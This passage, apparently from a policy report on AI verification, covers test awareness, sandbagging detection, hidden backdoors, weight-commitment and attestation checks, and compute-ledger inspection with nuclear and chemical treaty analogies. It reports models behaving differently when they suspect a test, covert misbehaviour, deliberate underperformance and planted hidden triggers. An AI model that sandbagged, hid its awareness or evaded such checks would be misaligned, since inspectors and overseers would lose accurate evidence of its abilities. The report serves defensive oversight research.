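Recent models can detect that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while working on a web-research benchmark, guessed that it was taking a test and which one it was. The later Opus 4.7 mentioned the possibility of a test in roughly 9% of transcripts in one of Anthropic's evaluations.

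It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what a model does. When Apollo Research and OpenAI removed remarks about being in a test from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. But Knecht and colleagues made similar edits to openly available reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). The effect may well differ from model to model.

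These studies measured conduct. A model that behaves better under observation is not necessarily hiding an ability, though being observed might also lead it to fail a test. *Propensities Please* describes a direct way to check whether a model is underperforming on purpose. The tester gives the model a harmless task, then repeats the task with a note that the result measures a dangerous capability. If the score drops, the model is probably holding back. An inspector could do this with black-box access and release only the two scores. This method would not catch a model like Cedar, which failed whenever the password was missing, regardless of the test's stated purpose.

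#### Awareness that a model does not mention

A model may recognise a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this in six open models. They derived a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, telling the model in one prompt of each pair that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then applied the probe to benchmark questions and real conversations.

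At each model's best layer, the probe had an AUROC above 0.7. Given a random benchmark question and a random real conversation, it would tell which was which more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a grader found no expressed awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the probe was little better than a random direction at predicting which answers would express it.

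An inspector who only reads a model's reasoning could therefore miss a good deal of awareness. The probe might also be responding to style and subject, which differ between benchmark questions and ordinary chat. Heidari and colleagues showed that random probes separated the two groups less well, but the probe could still be responding partly to style.

With access to activations, an inspector could also try to steer a model to suppress its awareness of being tested. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering can reduce a model's performance, and one model returned empty answers. If a steered model scores higher, the inspector has learned something about its ability, but a lower score may only mean that the steering damaged the model.

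### Is white-box access worth having?

Apollo Research argues that evaluators should now assume that models are always aware they are being tested and that this awareness distorts every black-box result. It asks for access to activations, steerable endpoints, the model's full written reasoning, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards.

Apollo's argument for inspecting activations is that safety training may stop a model from expressing a bad goal without removing it, and that a developer will find it harder to train away the internal traces than the visible ones. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview supports this. The model mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, while tools that read its activations found unspoken awareness of testing in 6.5%. Apollo earns its income from evaluations of this kind, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

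Critics can reply that these signals are hard to interpret and that researchers have tested the tools mainly on artificial cases. In the sandbagging game, the organisers could use the password to check whether the probe was right. Nobody has a password for Mythos Preview, so the 6.5% can't be checked in the same way. A probe that works on one model may also fail on another. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites work by Natarajan and colleagues, who found that probes vary between models and transfer poorly from one type of deception to another.

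The tools may also seem more effective on artificial cases than they would be on real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that planting a behaviour through brief training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A behaviour that emerged over months of training might be more widely spread and harder to find.

This reply is convincing against using activations to pass or fail a model. It is much weaker against deeper access in general, because fine-tuning, which Apollo also asks for, was the most effective method in the sandbagging game. Ordinary fine-tuning needs only grey-box access, so inspectors would do well to ask for it first. Activations could then help them decide which tasks to fine-tune on. For example, a raised deception score on hacking tasks would have been a good reason to train on those tasks before the time ran out.

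### What the undetectability theorem implies

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser and colleagues, proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) a hidden behaviour that no efficient test can detect. Inspectors therefore cannot expect a general method that is guaranteed to find everything a developer might plant.

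The theorem does not mean that any particular model contains such a behaviour, or that an inspector could not find an ability the developer suppressed carelessly. Its scope also depends on the inspector's access. The black-box version applies to any machine-learning model. The white-box version, which defeats even an inspector who has the weights and the training data, covers only certain simpler learning methods. In that version, the developer tampers with the random numbers used in training, so an inspector would have to check how the model was trained as well as the finished model.

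Detecting a hidden behaviour is also different from overcoming it. The blue team unlocked Cedar without finding its password or knowing it had one. The theorem does not establish how often this would work against a more careful developer.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that a common way of planting a trigger cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. In his setting, the attacker influences the model only through the labels on its training examples, which tell it which inputs contain the trigger. Let S be a set of m such examples, let Train(S) be the resulting model, and let B(M, x) equal 1 if the hidden behaviour of a model M appears on input x. Then

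h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is itself a program that recognises the trigger, and it has learned to do so from m examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the process and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot teach it to the model this way either. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this, and no trigger was both effective and impossible to recover.

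This would help a company that had already caught some of the triggers in an attack on its model. It would be much less useful to an inspector who doubts the developer, because the developer controls all of training, not just the labels, and an inspector who has never seen the trigger work has no examples to learn from.

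## How could inspectors tell that the model tested is the model in use?

Inspectors can get good evidence that a developer's public servers run the tested model if the developer lets them check those servers. They have much less evidence about copies that the developer uses privately. Even identical weights do not show that two systems have the same abilities, because abilities also depend on tools and settings.

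The hash in an enclave's signed report identifies the weights under test, but other machines may run different ones. Mismatches happen even when nobody is hiding a dangerous ability. *One Token Is Enough* (Gao et al., 2026) examined 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that the answers from 11 were statistically incompatible with the reference weights. Some mismatches are accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) mentions a bug in Anthropic's service that stopped the model from choosing its most likely words and went unnoticed for weeks.

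Gao and colleagues could make their comparison because anyone can download Llama. For a secret model, inspectors need another way to check that the model they tested is the one running on the servers.

### Committing to the weights

The simplest link is a commitment, a short value that fixes a file without revealing it. The developer picks a random number r and publishes

c = H(r ‖ W)

where W is the file of weights and H is the hash function. The developer cannot later find a different file that gives the same c. The random number protects the developer's privacy. Without it, anyone could hash publicly available models and discover whether the developer had simply used one of them.

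Commitments are a mature technology and take very little computation. A computer that hashes 2 gigabytes a second would hash a trillion-weight model (2 terabytes) in about 17 minutes. The enclave should compute c itself from the weights it tests, so that the inspector doesn't have to trust the developer to report it correctly.

A commitment stops the developer from claiming later that it submitted a different file, but not from keeping other versions and selling one of those. A compressed copy of the tested model also has a different hash, even if it behaves almost identically, so a developer that serves several compressed versions would need to commit to each one and show how it made them.

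### Attesting the servers

The next step is to run the public service in enclaves as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests establishing a model's authenticity by showing that the same code and weights run in the enclave during evaluation and deployment. Each server would load the weights, compute c and include c in its attestation report. Before sending a request, a customer's software would check the report and encrypt the request so that only that server could read it.

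Anyone who trusts the chip maker can take this as proof that the server answering the customer loaded the tested weights. Pour Demain's trial showed that the slowdown in ordinary use is small, but the technology is not yet practical for the largest models.

Its main weakness is that valid reports from 100 servers are no evidence about the 101st. Customers can help enforce the rule if their software refuses to use any server without a valid report, but this works only for servers that outside customers use. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult to monitor every running copy of a model. They suggest preventing the weights from leaving a particular data centre and watching that data centre closely.

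### Re-running live replies

Inspectors can also take real replies from the service and check whether the committed model would have produced them. The public servers don't need enclaves for this, but the check must run on a machine that both sides trust with the weights.

The obvious method is to send the same prompt again and compare the answers. It fails because models choose their words partly at random, and because small rounding differences between machines can change a word. Karvonen and colleagues get round the first problem by having both sides use the same random seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices. For each possible next token i, the model computes a score ℓ_i. The software adds random noise g_i, scaled by a setting T called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

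z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

With the same seed, the checker gets the same noise. If the service reported token a but the checker's highest total belongs to token b, the checker records the gap z_b − z_a. Rounding causes small, occasional gaps, while a different model causes larger and more frequent ones.

In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the service ran the model as declared. The method could detect a model compressed to 4 bits per weight almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and on the largest model some were hard to detect when the service and the checker used different GPUs. Checking a reply takes less GPU time than writing it, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished reply at once.

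Karvonen and colleagues note that their method requires the weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model. The developer could remove that obstacle by loading the committed model and a sample of logged conversations into an enclave that releases only the match scores, which would also keep customers' conversations private. Nobody appears to have tried this combination on a commercial model.

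#### Stopping the developer from choosing the sample

A developer that knew which replies the inspector would check could use the tested model for those and another model for the rest. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) points out this flaw in an earlier scheme, in which the checker asked for evidence only after the service had replied. To prevent this, the developer would commit to its records as it served each request, for example by publishing a hash every hour of all that hour's prompts, replies and seeds. The inspector would choose which replies to check only after that.

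The developer might still leave conversations out of the log. Inspectors could test for this by posing as customers and checking that their own conversations appear.

The formula for rare abilities also gives the number of checks needed. If the developer uses a different model for 1% of requests, and every check of a reply from that model detects the substitution, about 300 random checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the developer uses the other model for one request in 10,000, the inspector needs about 30,000 checks for the same chance. At 300 tokens each, that is 9 million tokens. Karvonen and colleagues quote a few dollars per million tokens for generating text, so the checks would cost tens of dollars. Access to accurate logs is a bigger problem than the cost of checking.

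#### Why a determined cheat is different

Most research on this subject assumes that a provider would substitute a cheaper model to save money. An inspector looking for dangerous abilities worries instead that the developer is secretly serving a stronger model. This difference matters for a quicker variant of the method, which compares compressed records of a model's activations and can detect 4-bit compression of the model after two tokens.

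A cheater could generate a reply with one model, run the text through the declared model, and submit the activations from that second run. A provider trying to save money has no reason to do this, because it would still have to pay to run the full model, but a developer hiding a capability might accept the expense. Comparing tokens under a shared random seed is safer, because the reply itself has to match what the declared model would have written.

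#### Proofs instead of re-runs

A zero-knowledge proof would let customers check a reply without an enclave or a copy of the weights. These proofs now take much less computation than they did until recently. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists an earlier system that took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens, or about 0.39 seconds per token.

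In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100, or 0.009 seconds per token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. The comparison is rough because the two systems used different hardware and models, but the improvement is large.

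FlashProve takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Each proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. Proving a reply takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. That rules out proving every reply, but a developer asked to prove one in every 1,000, chosen at random, would need only 7–9% more GPU time.

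The prototype can only prove the output of a version of the model that uses 4-bit weights and whole-number arithmetic, whereas ordinary services use decimals. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched the whole-number version's top choice at every position. A developer that wanted exact proofs would have to serve the whole-number version, and inspectors would have to test that version. Looser matching is possible but gives less assurance. The code is also an unmaintained research release, and Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its products.

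Anthropic has gone further with a separate prototype for its own use. It runs on Anthropic's live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights, according to an October 2026 update to the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap. So inspectors would be asking developers to share a check that at least one developer already wants for its own security.

### Recording how the weights were made

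The checks described so far can show that two models differ, but not how one became the other. If the developer replaces the tested model, training records can help inspectors find out whether the new one is a lightly adjusted copy or something much more capable.

In an approach called proof-of-learning, the developer saves the model's weights at intervals during training, along with the data used between saves. An inspector repeats the training for some of these intervals and checks that it produces the next saved weights. However, *SciCheck* (2026) cites later work showing that someone can forge records that pass this check with less work than honest training takes. Detecting code and data designed to fool such checks is an open problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

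*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that makes forgery harder by recording every update to the weights. It takes a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after each update, signs the fingerprints and chains them to the previous record. It also repeats a random 1% of updates to check that they followed the declared procedure. If there were 300 bad updates, these repeats would have about a 5% chance of missing them all, but if there were only ten, the chance would be 90%. The fingerprints also expose any change made to the weights between one record and the next, because it breaks the chain.

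The system added at most 19% to training time on a model with 2 billion weights, but a trillion-weight model is 500 times larger. The design also assumes that the developer cannot alter or imitate a scrambled program running on its own machine. That assumption is reasonable for an academic leaderboard, the use Liu and Sharma built the system for, but weak for a company with a lot to hide. An enclave could run the program more securely.

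Zero-knowledge proofs of training avoid this assumption but are much slower. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning takes about two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A 1,000-step run would take a few minutes to perform and 34 to 69 hours to prove.

Chips could also keep records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a later version of Scher and Thiergart's report, describes chips that occasionally save a signed hash of the weights in their memory. It estimates that this is one to five years away.

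For now, the most practical record may be a simple one like that in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which publishes commitments to the training data, starting weights and final weights for each run. Even without a proof of every step, a developer that signed such a record would be making a specific claim that inspectors could test by repeating part of the run in an enclave.

All these records cover only the training that the developer chose to record. Someone can copy the finished weights to another machine and train them further without adding anything to the record.

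### When the weights match but the system differs

People use a system built around the weights, and a developer can change what that system can do without touching them.

Safety filters are often separate programs that block dangerous requests or replies. Anthropic's roadmap mentions exemptions from such filters for trusted users, so the same weights can be in use both with and without filters. Instructions added to the start of every conversation can also change a model's behaviour. Tools can make up for missing knowledge, for instance by letting the model look up a paper that wasn't in its training data.

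The inference budget, or how much computing the system may use on a task, can matter just as much. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts. If it can try 50 times and tell when it has succeeded, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. An inspector who allowed only one attempt would seriously underestimate what the model can do with 50.

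Developers could therefore commit to a whole configuration:

C = H(r ‖ weights ‖ fine-tuned additions ‖ instructions ‖ filters ‖ tools ‖ limits)

Attested servers would report C instead of a hash of the weights alone. The list needs to include the fine-tuned additions because low-rank adaptation leaves the original weights unchanged. A server that hashed only the main file would report the old hash while running effectively a new model.

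This still leaves out anything customers add. They can write their own instructions, connect the model to their own tools and retry as often as they can afford. It makes more sense to test the strongest setup the developer's rules permit than the default one.

### Versions that only the developer uses

A developer may keep its strongest version for its own staff. That version might still need safety tests, be too expensive to sell, or be more useful for the company's own research than as a product. Every check on the public service would still pass, because that service would be running the tested model.

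Whether an inspector may ask about a version that never leaves the company depends on how the rules define the risk. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), which the company says follows existing US state law, defines catastrophic risk as arising from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". That definition covers such a version, but a rule that applied only to deployed models might not.

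The technical checks could work on internal servers too. Anthropic's roadmap says the company now signs all its internal token traffic, which has already revealed one harmless fault. An inspector could re-run a sample of signed internal replies in the same way as public ones. The company also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, according to the roadmap.

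But Anthropic built these measures to protect itself from theft, sabotage and manipulation. An inspector worried about the company's own conduct would also need assurance that the logs cover every internal server. Internal servers have no customers who could notice a missing entry, and inspectors cannot easily pose as employees. Embedded assessors, who work inside the company, could more easily find out which models the staff use.

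### A model that changes in April and May

Suppose the institute inspects Larkfield's model in March and, as before, gets 21 useful answers to its 300 questions. The enclave publishes commitments to the weights and to the configuration, which includes no tools. In April, Larkfield uses low-rank adaptation to fine-tune the model on laboratory protocols. In May, it adds a search engine and a tool for running code. If Larkfield doesn't disclose these changes, the checks would differ in what they detect.

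| Check | April: fine-tuning | May: new tools |
|---|---|---|
| March commitment alone | No | No |
| Attested servers, main weights only | No, because the main file is the same | No |
| Attested servers, full configuration | Yes | Yes, for tools on Larkfield's servers |
| Re-running live replies | Probably, with enough replies about laboratory work | No, because the April model still wrote the replies |
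| Training records | Yes, if they cover the April run | No, because no training took place |

The re-runs might take a while to reveal the April change. Fine-tuning on laboratory protocols may hardly affect a conversation about holiday plans, so the inspector might need thousands of random samples to get a relevant one. The column's entry for May assumes that the inspector has already switched to the April model as the reference. The search results would appear in the log as input to the model, so a program comparing only the model's output would find nothing wrong.

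#### What should trigger a new inspection

Under a strict rule, any change to the model would cancel the March result. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes earlier evaluation results as no longer valid for a modified model. That position is logically sound but could require a full inspection after every minor correction. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* proposes that developers update a model's system card, the document describing its tests and risks, if they have "substantially revised" the model. That standard is more practical, but somebody other than the developer should decide what counts as substantial.

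A reasonable compromise is to require a notice and a quick repeat of the March test for every change to the configuration. Repeating the test in the enclave takes fairly little work, because both sides have already approved the test code and Larkfield still hasn't seen the questions. Suppose the two sides had agreed to a full inspection if the share of useful answers rose by more than three percentage points. If the April model answered 36 of the 300 questions usefully, or 12%, it would get a full inspection. Larkfield's record of the training data would help the institute decide what else to test.

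The institute should compare each version with the last one that had a full inspection. If it compared each version only with the one before, a model that gained two points a month would never trigger the rule, even though it would gain 12 points in six months.

The quick repeat would miss the May change because the weights are the same and the test includes no tools, so the score would stay at about 12%. Adding a tool that could help with a dangerous task should therefore be enough to trigger a new test, with a simulated search engine and the code tool running inside the enclave.

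Signs of evasion should also trigger an inspection, such as a live reply that the declared model would not have written, a conversation missing from the log, or a public server without a valid report. The March result should expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, even if Larkfield changes nothing, because customers may find better ways to prompt the model in that time and researchers may find better ways to test it.

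## Could inspectors find a model that was never submitted?

An enclave gives inspectors no evidence about a model that never enters it. If Larkfield submitted one model and trained a second in secret, the test of the first would produce the same score and valid signatures as it would if the second did not exist. Inspectors would have to find the second model by other means, such as counting chips, measuring electricity use or talking to staff. Those methods may eventually expose a secret training run that uses thousands of chips for months. They are much less likely to expose a secret model made by adapting an existing one, which can take only a few hours.

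### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has dealt with a similar problem for decades. States without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the agency, and its inspectors check that none of it goes into weapons. For the first 20 years or so, the inspectors concentrated on declared sites and assessed them one at a time.

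Inspections in Iraq showed the weakness of this approach. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, but the declared areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. The agency had no hard information about what went on in the rest.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare all its material and equipment for making nuclear weapons, and sent the IAEA to check. In its first declaration, Iraq denied having any weapons-usable material. The first inspection team found bombed buildings stripped of equipment, and signs of burned records. At another site, Tarmiya, the team noticed a huge electricity supply that didn't fit Iraq's claim that it made transformers there.

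Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs they had buried outside Tuwaitha. These turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium by a method the United States had abandoned decades earlier. Inspectors arrived unannounced at a military camp where they expected to find the magnets, but the guards refused to let them in. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and found nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment. In July, Iraq admitted to having almost 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

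A large secret AI data centre would also need a conspicuous amount of electricity. Import records would not have revealed all of Iraq's uranium, because the country produced some at home as a by-product of making fertiliser. A register of imported AI chips would similarly omit any that a state made for itself.

The inspectors had also set out to find centrifuges, a different way of enriching uranium. Thorne advised keeping an open mind about old methods, since a state that doesn't care about cost may use them. By the same reasoning, a system that tracks only the most advanced AI chips could miss a state willing to pay for a slow, inefficient training run on ordinary chips.

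### Correct and complete declarations

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Let D be the set of items that a state declares and T the set that it actually has and ought to declare. Then

correct: D ⊆ T

complete: T ⊆ D

An enclave can help to establish that Larkfield's declared model is what the company says it is, even if the company has left another model off its list. Similarly, Iraq could have correctly described every gram of material in the declared part of Tuwaitha and still have left out its weapons programme.

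The IAEA's agreements already gave it the authority to check whether states' declarations were complete, but it needed more information and access. In 1997, its board approved the Additional Protocol, which states can choose to add to their agreements. According to the IAEA, the protocol gives inspectors access to any building on a nuclear site at two or 24 hours' notice. They can also take environmental samples outside those sites and receive information about the whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to nuclear waste, including research and exports of sensitive equipment. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021) gives two purposes for the additional access: to provide assurance that no undeclared material exists and to resolve inconsistencies in a state's reports.

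Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports that the IAEA considers itself able to give credible assurance about undeclared material only in states with both a safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. Even there, the work is slow. The IAEA says 137 states had both in 2024. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. In another 61, it could vouch only for the declared material because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material.

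In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) explains that the IAEA also depends on national intelligence services, which have spies and satellites, to volunteer information that helps it identify suspect sites. The agency investigates such sites much more often where the Additional Protocol is in force. Baker finds that this stronger system has had no known major failures, whereas the older one repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. His record would not include programmes that were never discovered, but the contrast is still encouraging.

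### Inspections on demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members act on a suspicion more directly. Besides routine inspections of declared sites, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any facility or location in another member's territory. Under *Article IX*, the inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its point of entry. The state must provide access, but may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty and propose other ways to show that it is complying. The treaty organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope.

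Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that strict accounting works well for things like missiles, which are few and fairly easy to detect, while chemistry mostly calls for risk assessment and spot checks. AI has something in common with both, because inspectors can count advanced chips, but the same chips can train a permitted model one week and a forbidden one the next.

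As of 2021, no state had requested a challenge inspection, although the treaty had been in force since 1997. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection. Members still require the treaty organisation, the OPCW, to stay ready to carry one out (OPCW 2025). The threat of inspection may deter some cheating, but it is hard to know how much when nobody has acted on it.

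Twelve hours' notice would also be far too long for software. A connection running at 10 gigabits a second can copy a trillion-weight model in 27 minutes, and a pocket-sized drive can hold it. The developer could send the weights elsewhere and erase the originals with more than 11 hours to spare. Chemical inspectors can send samples from a site to independent laboratories, but a deleted model leaves no residue to collect. It may leave traces in computer logs, but the developer controls those logs.

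The chips are much harder to hide. Nobody could remove 100,000 of them from a data centre in half a day without attracting attention. Short-notice inspections would therefore be better at confirming that an undeclared data centre exists than at finding an undeclared model.

There may also be less time to respond than with nuclear weapons. Brundage notes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that the Iran nuclear agreement aimed to keep the country about a year from a weapon, so that others would have time to react. He thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system could conceivably take hours, minutes or even seconds, though the most dangerous work may still take months.

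### Tracking chips and looking for hidden data centres

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose focusing on tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings. Advanced chips pass through a narrow supply chain. Brundage points out that there is only one TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of them, and only one ASML, the Dutch company that supplies TSMC's most advanced machines. Inspectors could record chips as they left the factory, then use cameras and repeat counts to check that they stayed in their declared data centres. This needs no new technology, but inspectors would need access to the buildings.

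New chips could also report their own locations. A trusted server would send a chip a random challenge and time its signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the distance d between them can be at most

d = c × t ÷ 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time. A reply within 10 milliseconds would place the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers could narrow this down to a region without revealing the exact address. But if someone extracted the chip's signing key, another machine could answer in its place.

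Such a register would have to be very accurate. In a country with a million AI chips, 5,000 missing chips would be only 0.5%. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of about that many chips, in different places, could be used together for one large training run.

Electricity use could reveal a large hidden site. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a site with 100,000 chips would need 140 megawatts, which would be difficult to explain away. A site with 5,000 chips would need only 7 megawatts, and its owner could more easily pass it off as a factory or an ordinary data centre. Brundage thinks it may be quite feasible to track the world's ten largest data centres, but much harder to track the top 100, let alone the top 1,000. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to other checks.

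*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) rates the feasibility of mandatory hardware inventories as low for now, because no international body has the power to require them. Krawec is more optimistic about an AI equivalent of the IAEA's open-source database, which gathers news, government publications, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day for analysts to review. Independent researchers could build the AI version without anyone's permission and include shipping information about computer hardware. It would be incomplete, but it could help inspectors decide where to look.

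### Balancing a compute ledger

Compute accounting is meant to show what a data centre's chips are doing, which its location alone does not reveal. The site keeps a record of its work, inspectors check that the record is accurate, and then they calculate whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a violation.

Suppose Larkfield has a site with n = 100,000 chips. Each can perform r = 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at full speed (a FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one basic step of arithmetic). In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve a utilisation u of 40%. A year has about t = 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. The site's total work for the year is then

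C = n × r × u × t = 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Larkfield's ledger might look like this:

| Use | Share of the year's computing | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the declared model | 40% | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Answering customers | 35% | 4.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Declared experiments | 20% | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Unexplained | 5% | 6.3 × 10²⁵ |

An unexplained 5% of the site's computing for the year is about three times what the research institute Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023. It equals 5,000 chips running all year, or the whole site running for 18 days. To rule out a secret training run the size of GPT-4's, the inspectors would have to account for more than 98% of the site's computing.

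The utilisation figure makes this especially difficult. If the chips really achieved 42%, the site did 5% more work than the ledger shows, and the ledger could balance while leaving out a run of 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Larkfield could therefore hide a model by slightly understating its software's efficiency. Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to work out how to estimate a job's best possible utilisation and the power use that should go with it.

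Inspectors also have to check the explained rows. They could repeat a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, and compare the site's power use with what the work should have required. A developer might declare useless work that matches the power readings, so inspectors would also need to examine the code and data.

An annual ledger would also reveal a run the size of GPT-4's months too late, because the whole site could complete one in about six days. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. He calls for checks during training and a fast process for challenging suspicious activity.

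#### Limiting the connections between chips

Inspectors could make large training runs impractical on some chips instead of working out what every chip did. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still run models for customers, because sending text takes little bandwidth. Training one model across many groups would require sending gradients over the slow connections, and for a trillion-weight model these come to about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight.

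This method requires physical access to the site but no access to the developer's code. Better distributed training methods could weaken it by reducing the data that groups need to exchange. A single group of 128 chips working alone could also perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year at the speed in the Larkfield example. That is less than a tenth of GPT-4's training compute but far more than most fine-tuning needs.

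### Why a dangerous model may need little computing

The comparison with GPT-4 is too reassuring, because a developer doesn't have to train a model from scratch and so might need little computing power. As a rule of thumb, training a standard model takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token of training data, and running it takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token.

Suppose Larkfield fine-tunes all the weights of its trillion-weight model on 100 million tokens about laboratory work. This takes

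6 × 10¹² × 10⁸ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

or about 15 seconds of the whole site's time. It would need about 200 chips to hold everything in memory, and they would finish in roughly two hours. Low-rank adaptation would need less hardware still. No realistic ledger would balance to within 15 seconds a year.

Distillation can also take little compute. Suppose Larkfield trains a model with 10 billion weights on 100 billion tokens written by its large model. Training the small model takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Producing the text takes more, about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, but this is the same kind of work as answering customers, so Larkfield could record it as customer traffic, which makes up 35% of the ledger. If Larkfield collected the text from another company's model instead, most of the computing would appear on that company's ledger.

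Even a new model requires less computing as methods become more efficient. If the amount needed for a given level of ability halved every year, matching GPT-4 after three years would take an eighth of the original computing.

| Secret project | FLOP | Share of the site's year |
|---|---|---|
| A new model at GPT-4's scale | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.6% |
| A model as capable as GPT-4, three years of efficiency gains later | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.2% |
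| Distillation, including writing the text | 2 × 10²³ | 0.02% |
| Fine-tuning an existing model | 6 × 10²⁰ | 0.00005% |

So a ledger accurate enough to catch dangerous projects this year might not be accurate enough next year, even if the inspectors make no mistakes. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain new abilities by using more computing power when they answer, with no new training run to detect.

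Baker and colleagues accept that nobody can permanently prevent a given capability from spreading. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems, so that others can prepare defences before similar abilities become cheap. They argue for excluding small-scale computing because checking it could mean intruding on smaller clusters and even home computers. That limit is reasonable, but a short fine-tuning run on a very capable model could use little computing and still be dangerous.

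### People who know about the model

Staff may know about a secret model that no sensor would detect. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, credits Iranian whistleblowers with revealing their country's secret nuclear programme. This gave IAEA inspectors a reason to investigate, and other governments could use their finding that the programme violated the treaty.

Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a secret model when more people know about it. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is about 87%. With ten people, it is less than 10%. Building a secret data centre would probably involve hundreds of employees and contractors, while a handful of trusted engineers could fine-tune a model. The estimate for the larger group may be too high, because people's decisions aren't independent. A state that threatens one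 employee's family can frighten all the others.

Inspectors could also interview staff, for example by asking several engineers separately about their work in a particular month and comparing the answers with the ledger. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie-detection technology might help, but warn that governments could abuse it. Intelligence agencies can investigate without the developer's cooperation, but they may be unwilling to explain how they know something, which makes their claims harder for others to check.

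### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers. Each layer is meant to cover all four of their subgoals, so that if one layer fails, the others can compensate.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep records of their own activity for confidential analysis | Some features are already common, but probably not secure enough against states |
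| Network taps | Separate devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Some versions could fit existing chips, but the strongest need redesigned hardware |
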